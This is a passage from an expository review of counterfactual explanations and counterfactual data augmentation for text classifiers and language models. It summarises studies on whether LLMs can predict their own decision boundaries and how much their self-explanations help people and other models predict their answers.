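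*TIGTEC* (2023) objects that Polyjuice has to learn from existing counterfactual pairs, which many tasks lack. A newer language model can edit text on request without such training, but if asked only to make a review negative, it will probably change the opinion rather than replace "romantic" with "horror", so it may miss the fault. A developer therefore has to run the classifier on the edits and measure their size and fluency. People should also label the edited texts, because a changed prediction exposes a fault only if the correct label stayed the same. The test with a copy of the classifier applies here too, since a fluent edit can still exploit a quirk of one network.

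### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

When a language model both makes the decision and writes the counterfactual, the obvious check is to give it the edited text and see whether its decision changes. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues did this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), using tasks small enough to test every possible input. In one task, the model used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education gave 1,920 combinations. The researchers described each combination to the model in words and recorded its prediction, so they knew exactly where its decision changed. The other two tasks were to predict, from four features each, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease.

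For each case, the researchers asked the model to revise the description so that it would have made the opposite prediction. They then submitted the revised description in a new conversation that didn't include the original prediction or the request. In a separate run, they asked for the smallest change that would work and explained how they measured the size of a change.

Their measure divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. Suppose a model predicts a price below $1.5 million for a house with three bedrooms, two bathrooms, one floor and 2,000 square feet. The nearest house with a predicted price above $1.5 million is the same except that it has 6,000 square feet, which puts it at a distance of 0.11. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, the distance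 is 0.75 and the excess distance is 0.64.

The seven models included Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 and o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. The main results were:

| Measure | Any change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate on the income task | 97% | 36% |
| Flip rate of o3 | 100% on every task | About 40% |
| Excess distance of o3 on incomes, houses and heart disease | 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02 |
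| Counterfactuals that matched a nearest one, all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |

When o3 could make any change to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest possible house 46% of the time. This changes the prediction but doesn't show whether one more bedroom would have been enough. When the models had to find the smallest change, they usually changed too little. The low excess distances in the last column make these edits look better than they are, because the column includes only successful flips, and a tiny edit succeeds mainly when the original case was already close to the decision boundary.

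Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. They reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the failed counterfactuals failed every time, so unstable predictions were not the main problem there. Arithmetic was not the only problem either, since o3 always picked the nearest of four houses in a separate test. None of the 30 reasoning traces they read from DeepSeek-R1 70B included an attempt to predict the model's own answer to the revised description. Instructing the model to make that prediction raised its flip rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

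A self-written counterfactual is therefore a claim that the user has to test. Suppose a model rates a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as high risk, and its counterfactual is that it would have predicted low risk at 110. A doctor can submit the patient's details with 110 in a new conversation. If the prediction changes, she can try 122 and keep halving the interval. Five of these further tests are enough to find a whole number at which the prediction changes for this patient, but they don't show whether lowering his blood pressure would protect him.

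### Why the new conversation matters

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much the earlier conversation affects the check. They tested seven models on six data sets. One contained school mathematics problems, which the models had to revise to produce a given answer. In one problem, someone fills a box with sweets until it weighs 2 pounds, triples the weight, adds 2 pounds and doubles the total, which makes 16. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to change the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model replaced the first 2 pounds with 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, and when the researchers submitted it, the model answered 26. (Starting with 3.5 pounds would have worked.)

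On the mathematics problems, no model reached its target in more than 13% of cases in a new conversation, but five of the seven did in more than half of cases when the earlier conversation was still in the context. Having just seen the target makes a model more likely to repeat it, so asking in the same chat whether a counterfactual would have changed the answer gives very weak confirmation. For DeepSeek-R1 32B on short film reviews, however, the earlier conversation lowered the flip rate from 92% to 54%.

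The mathematics problems were much harder than the reviews, because the model had to reach one particular number. On the short reviews, where the only alternative is the opposite label, six of the seven models had flip rates between 84% and 99% in a new conversation.

In the published figures for Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' basic experiment, the larger model of the same family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and worse in five, although they write that smaller models tend to succeed more often than larger ones. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, also found that larger models did better. They tested ten models from two families, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each doubling in size went with a rise of 12 percentage points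 in the flip rate.

Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. Kalyvas and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had found the evidence behind their own decisions. However, scoring edits by their overlap with human evidence can penalise an accurate explanation of a faulty model. If a model relies on the word "horror", an edit to that word explains its decision, but annotators would have no reason to mark it. Kalyvas and colleagues found a related problem when they asked models to name the important words before editing them. The edits became smaller and closer to the human evidence but flipped fewer decisions, so an explanation can look more sensible while describing the model less well.

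These results don't settle whether language models can find the smallest change that works. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how similar each counterfactual was to the original text, but not how far it was from the nearest counterfactual that would have worked. In the 2025 experiment with incomes and houses, where that distance was known, more capable models were not clearly better. All three studies used models that are no longer current, so newer ones might do better.

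### When self-explanations do help

A model may correctly say that age matters to its prediction even if it can't say at what age the prediction would change. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this weaker kind of self-knowledge. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to answer questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and to explain their answers in ordinary prose. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

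The measure of success is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations remove, a gain similar to the one for repaired image classifiers. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%. Explanations from the 18 models produced gains of 11% to 37% and raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Most of this benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family, the gains were only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower. For Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with those of other models. The difference is evidence of some self-knowledge, but over nine-tenths of the gain for Claude came from information that another model could supply.

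Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Someone who trusted the stated principle would have made the wrong prediction, with no warning that the victims' sex affected the decision.

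*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports that a model's explanations help people, as well as language models, to predict its answers. In its tests with two language models as predictors, explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. These figures may overstate how much explanations improve judgement. On one type of yes-or-no question, the weaker predictor's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, presumably because declining to guess counted as an error. If so, an explanation that merely encouraged guessing would raise the score.

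An auditor can use a model's explanation as a list of features to test. If the explanation mentions age, she can change the age and see whether the answer changes. She should test sex as well, even if the explanation doesn't mention it.

### Rewritten texts as training data

Developers can also train models on edited texts. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) had people rewrite film reviews to reverse the opinion while changing as little else as possible. If someone turns a positive review of a romantic film into a negative one, "romantic" appears once with each label, so it no longer helps a classifier guess the opinion.

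They did the same for natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The answer depends on both sentences, but in ordinary training data the second alone is known to often give it away. A classifier that saw only the second sentence got 69% of the answers right. After training that included the rewritten pairs, it got only 44% right, as intended, because the second sentence alone no longer gave away the answer.

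For classifiers that saw both sentences, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Training pairs | Ordinary test pairs | Rewritten test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 49.6 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 55.4 |
| 8,300 original and rewritten | 73.5 | 67.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 64.3 |

A classifier trained on 8,300 examples that included rewrites did slightly better on rewritten pairs than one trained on 500,000 ordinary examples. On ordinary pairs, it did worse than one trained on 8,300 original examples. The rewritten test pairs came from the same kind of rewriting as the new training data, so they don't show whether the classifier would cope better with text from another source.

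Later work explains why it may not. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that people usually change only some of the features that legitimately determine the label. Take the review "A brilliant film. I watched it twice." A worker replaces "brilliant" with "dreadful" and labels the result negative. "I watched it twice" now appears once with each label, just as "romantic" did, so the classifier learns to ignore it, even though watching a film twice is a sign of liking it. The same happens to everything else the workers leave unchanged, whether or not it is relevant. A classifier that has learned only about adjectives may then fail on reviews that express opinions in other ways.

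*AutoCAD* (2022) notes that rewriting can also create new spurious features when workers' edits lack variety. For example, if they produce most contradictions by adding "not", the classifier can learn to look for "not" instead of comparing the sentences.

Wu and colleagues used Polyjuice to generate more varied edits, which people labeled instead of writing. To control for the amount of data, they trained one sentiment classifier on 4,000 original texts and 2,000 counterfactuals, and another on 6,000 original texts. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test sentences (92.7% and 92.9%). The counterfactuals raised accuracy from 88.9% to 90.7% on one collection of Twitter posts and from 86.5% to 89.7% on reviews that people had rewritten, but made little difference on reviews from Amazon and Yelp. For two other tasks, randomly chosen counterfactuals seemed no better than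 additional ordinary data in a pilot study, so the researchers had to direct the edits at particular patterns, such as prepositions. They also warn that adding as many counterfactuals as there are original texts can introduce new biases.

The smallest edit may not be the best one for training. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites with more varied language, which in some settings improved sentiment classifiers more than human-written rewrites did. A large edit makes it harder to see what flipped a decision, but it can teach a classifier about several legitimate features at once.

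### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent results are still mixed. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies classifiers that identify the opinion expressed about one aspect of something, such as a restaurant's service. Training with added counterfactuals that had passed a set of checks raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4% on the ordinary test and from 62.8% to 74.6% on counterfactual test pairs. With edits from a language model that was only prompted, accuracy on the pairs reached 68.7%. The checks therefore seem to account for about half of the improvement on the pairs, although this test favours classifiers trained on such pairs.

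The source of the edits also mattered in *Macro* (2026), which trains language models to write better counterfactuals in several languages. Adding Macro's counterfactuals to the training data improved accuracy on two data sets, while adding those from a rival method, DG-CF, lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. A model labelled the added texts. If it wrongly labels a favourable review of a horror film as negative, training on that label reinforces the mistake. The experiment measured accuracy only on original texts, which may contain the same correlations and so hide the damage.

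Rewording texts without changing their labels takes less work than producing counterfactuals. *AugGPT*, one of the baselines in *SALAD* (2025), uses GPT-3 to rephrase each sentence. A trial of counterfactuals should include a group with the same number of reworded texts, to separate the benefit of reversing the label from that of more varied language.

### Correcting a dataset or correcting one model

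The workers who rewrote reviews for Kaushik and colleagues didn't need to know how any classifier behaved, because they were correcting the dataset, which can benefit every classifier later trained on it. But writing counterfactuals by hand is slow. According to Wu and colleagues, each one takes a person four to five minutes, so 1,000 take 67 to 83 hours. They estimate that labelling Polyjuice's edits instead saves about 70% of the effort, which would leave 20 to 25 hours. Much of that work may address correlations that a given classifier doesn't use.

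MiCE searches for changes that affect one classifier, so its edits are more likely to reveal that classifier's faults. People rewriting reviews could easily have missed the classifier's reliance on ratings. Someone who turns a favourable review into a hostile one will sensibly lower a 7/10 rating too, so the rating will still match the label in the new data. MiCE left the praise in place and changed only the rating. If a person labels that edited review positive, it becomes a training example in which the rating and the opinion conflict. CFKD uses the same principle for images.

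Someone has to read each edited text and label it before a developer uses it for training. Ross and colleagues warn that using MiCE's edits carelessly as training data could make a classifier more biased. If the developer keeps the classifier's new label, she teaches it that an enthusiastic review with a rating of 4/10 is negative, which is the fault she wanted to remove. The corrected examples may also do little for another classifier with different faults, and she has to search for new edits after retraining.

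*Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (2023) proposes that a person use counterfactuals to find out which spurious features affect a classifier, then have a language model write more examples that target those features. For the film classifier, the developer could discover the problem with ratings from a few dozen MiCE edits, then request several hundred reviews in which the rating conflicts with the opinion. This needs fewer slow searches than explaining every review, and less labelling than rewriting the whole dataset. She should set aside some real reviews of this kind for testing, because success on the generated ones might only show that the classifier has learned the language model's style.
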